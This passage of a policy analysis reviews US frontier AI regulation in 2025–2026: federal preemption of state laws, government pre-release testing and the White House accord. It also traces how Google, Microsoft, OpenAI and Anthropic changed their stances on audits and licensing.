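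The FRONTIER Act could also weaken state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill, as introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those are the three subjects of the Illinois law. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep stricter state laws in force and override only weaker ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves her chances there, but Trump can still veto a bill.

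After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, Trump tried to override such laws without Congress. That December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's measures is a statute. The head of EPIC, which had asked NTIA for compulsory rules in 2023, argues that a President has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order itself probably cannot do so, but a court could still strike down part of a state law on other grounds, so developers cannot be sure that the Illinois audits will begin on time.

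### Testing agreements, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Voluntary measures grew faster than legal duties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has agreements with major developers to test models before release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The arrangement began under Biden and fulfils part of what Anthropic wanted from NIST in 2023, except that developers may decline testing.

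Trump's order of June 2026 builds on this. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes a framework in which companies may give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before release. That is about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's code of practice. Ropes & Gray (2026) adds that the National Security Agency will run classified benchmarks. Secrecy prevents developers from training their models to pass the tests. But outsiders cannot check whether the tests are any good, and a company that disagrees with a result will find it hard to argue its case in public.

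The order gives the testers no power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming. But after the events of 12 June, a developer could hardly assume that the government would do nothing with the information. "Voluntary" is slightly misleading for that reason, even though companies can legally refuse.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. No statute gives these evaluators a right of access or protects them if they write something the company dislikes, so each company can still negotiate what they may publish.

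On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The signatories are to have internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, but the accord has no legal force. A company that dismisses its auditor under the accord will risk bad publicity, whereas skipping an audit in Illinois in 2028 will risk a penalty of up to $1 million. The external auditor is still an advantage over the commitments of July 2023, which named no inspector of any kind. Microsoft signed those commitments but not the accord.

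### How the companies' positions changed

Google's position has mostly stayed the same. In its submission to the 2025 consultation on the US AI Action Plan, it again favoured existing regulators and sector-specific rules. It also asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models, arguing that a patchwork of different rules would be burdensome. That request was new, because no state had a frontier law in June 2023. Google also argued that developers often can't see much of how customers use their models, so responsibility should rest with whoever controls each step, the same division that had left nobody responsible for testing Heron.

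Microsoft, the firmest supporter of licences in 2023, moved away from that position. At the Senate hearing of May 2025, Brad Smith was among the executives urging light regulation, mainly on the grounds of American competitiveness. Microsoft could do this without renouncing its blueprint, since it had always wanted licences for only a few models. But it would have called for licensing at the hearing if it still considered it urgent.

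OpenAI has changed its position twice. It told NTIA that developers of future models could need licences, and left open whether anyone should require independent audits. In its 2025 Action Plan submission, it asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state laws, arguing that burdensome rules would help China catch up. A year later it publicly supported the Illinois bill, which makes audits compulsory. This moved its position on audits from step 4 (a voluntary practice) to step 1 (a legal duty) on the five-step scale. On 9 September 2026, it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

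So OpenAI wants binding federal law, as it did in 2023, but such a law need not require a licence. Supporting the Illinois audit is also a small concession, because the audit checks compliance with a framework that OpenAI writes. Still, OpenAI's change of position on audits is real. If it had merely wanted to look cooperative, it could have supported the bill and asked for the audit clause to be removed, since SB 53 had dropped its own audit clause the year before.

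Anthropic says its position has changed, though it seems to have returned to an earlier one. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so laws written too early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Amodei writes that the risks are now "clearly here". His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at finding security flaws showed that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure.

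He now wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties for models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft.

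In 2023, Anthropic asked for more than transparency. It also asked NTIA for mandatory red teaming before release, a risk threshold and a halt for models that crossed it. Anthropic was more tentative in a 2024 post, which the Californian committee quotes. It expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement but said that the regime would need years of trial and error. The June 2026 proposal repeats all three of the 2023 requests under new conditions.

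Anthropic's new version fixes several faults in its 2023 one, which never said who would decide that a model's safeguards were too weak. The new version gives that decision to the government. This power to block is slightly weaker than a licence, because Larkfield could go ahead with Heron unless officials objected, rather than having to wait for their approval. The difference may be small for Larkfield if testing is compulsory and takes a month.

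According to the committee, Anthropic's accompanying framework would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, a condition missing from Anthropic's 2023 list of requirements for auditors. Evaluators would generally be free to publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the company treated them. This conflicts with a Reuters report, which Anthropic partly disputed, that the company was seeking editorial control over its embedded evaluators four months after the proposal. The fairest test of Anthropic's sincerity is whether its own contracts give evaluators the freedom it wants Congress to require.

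Anthropic left open whether the tests would come from a government agency or from private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. In 2023 it had similarly offered a choice between NIST and independent researchers.

While Anthropic was asking for stronger legal restraints, it weakened its own. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it wanted to avoid slowing its development. The reasoning has some merit, but Anthropic would already have lost customers by pausing alone in September 2023, when it made the pledge. By 2026 it was willing to lose less to keep that pledge. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, provided that Anthropic published it and gave a reason.
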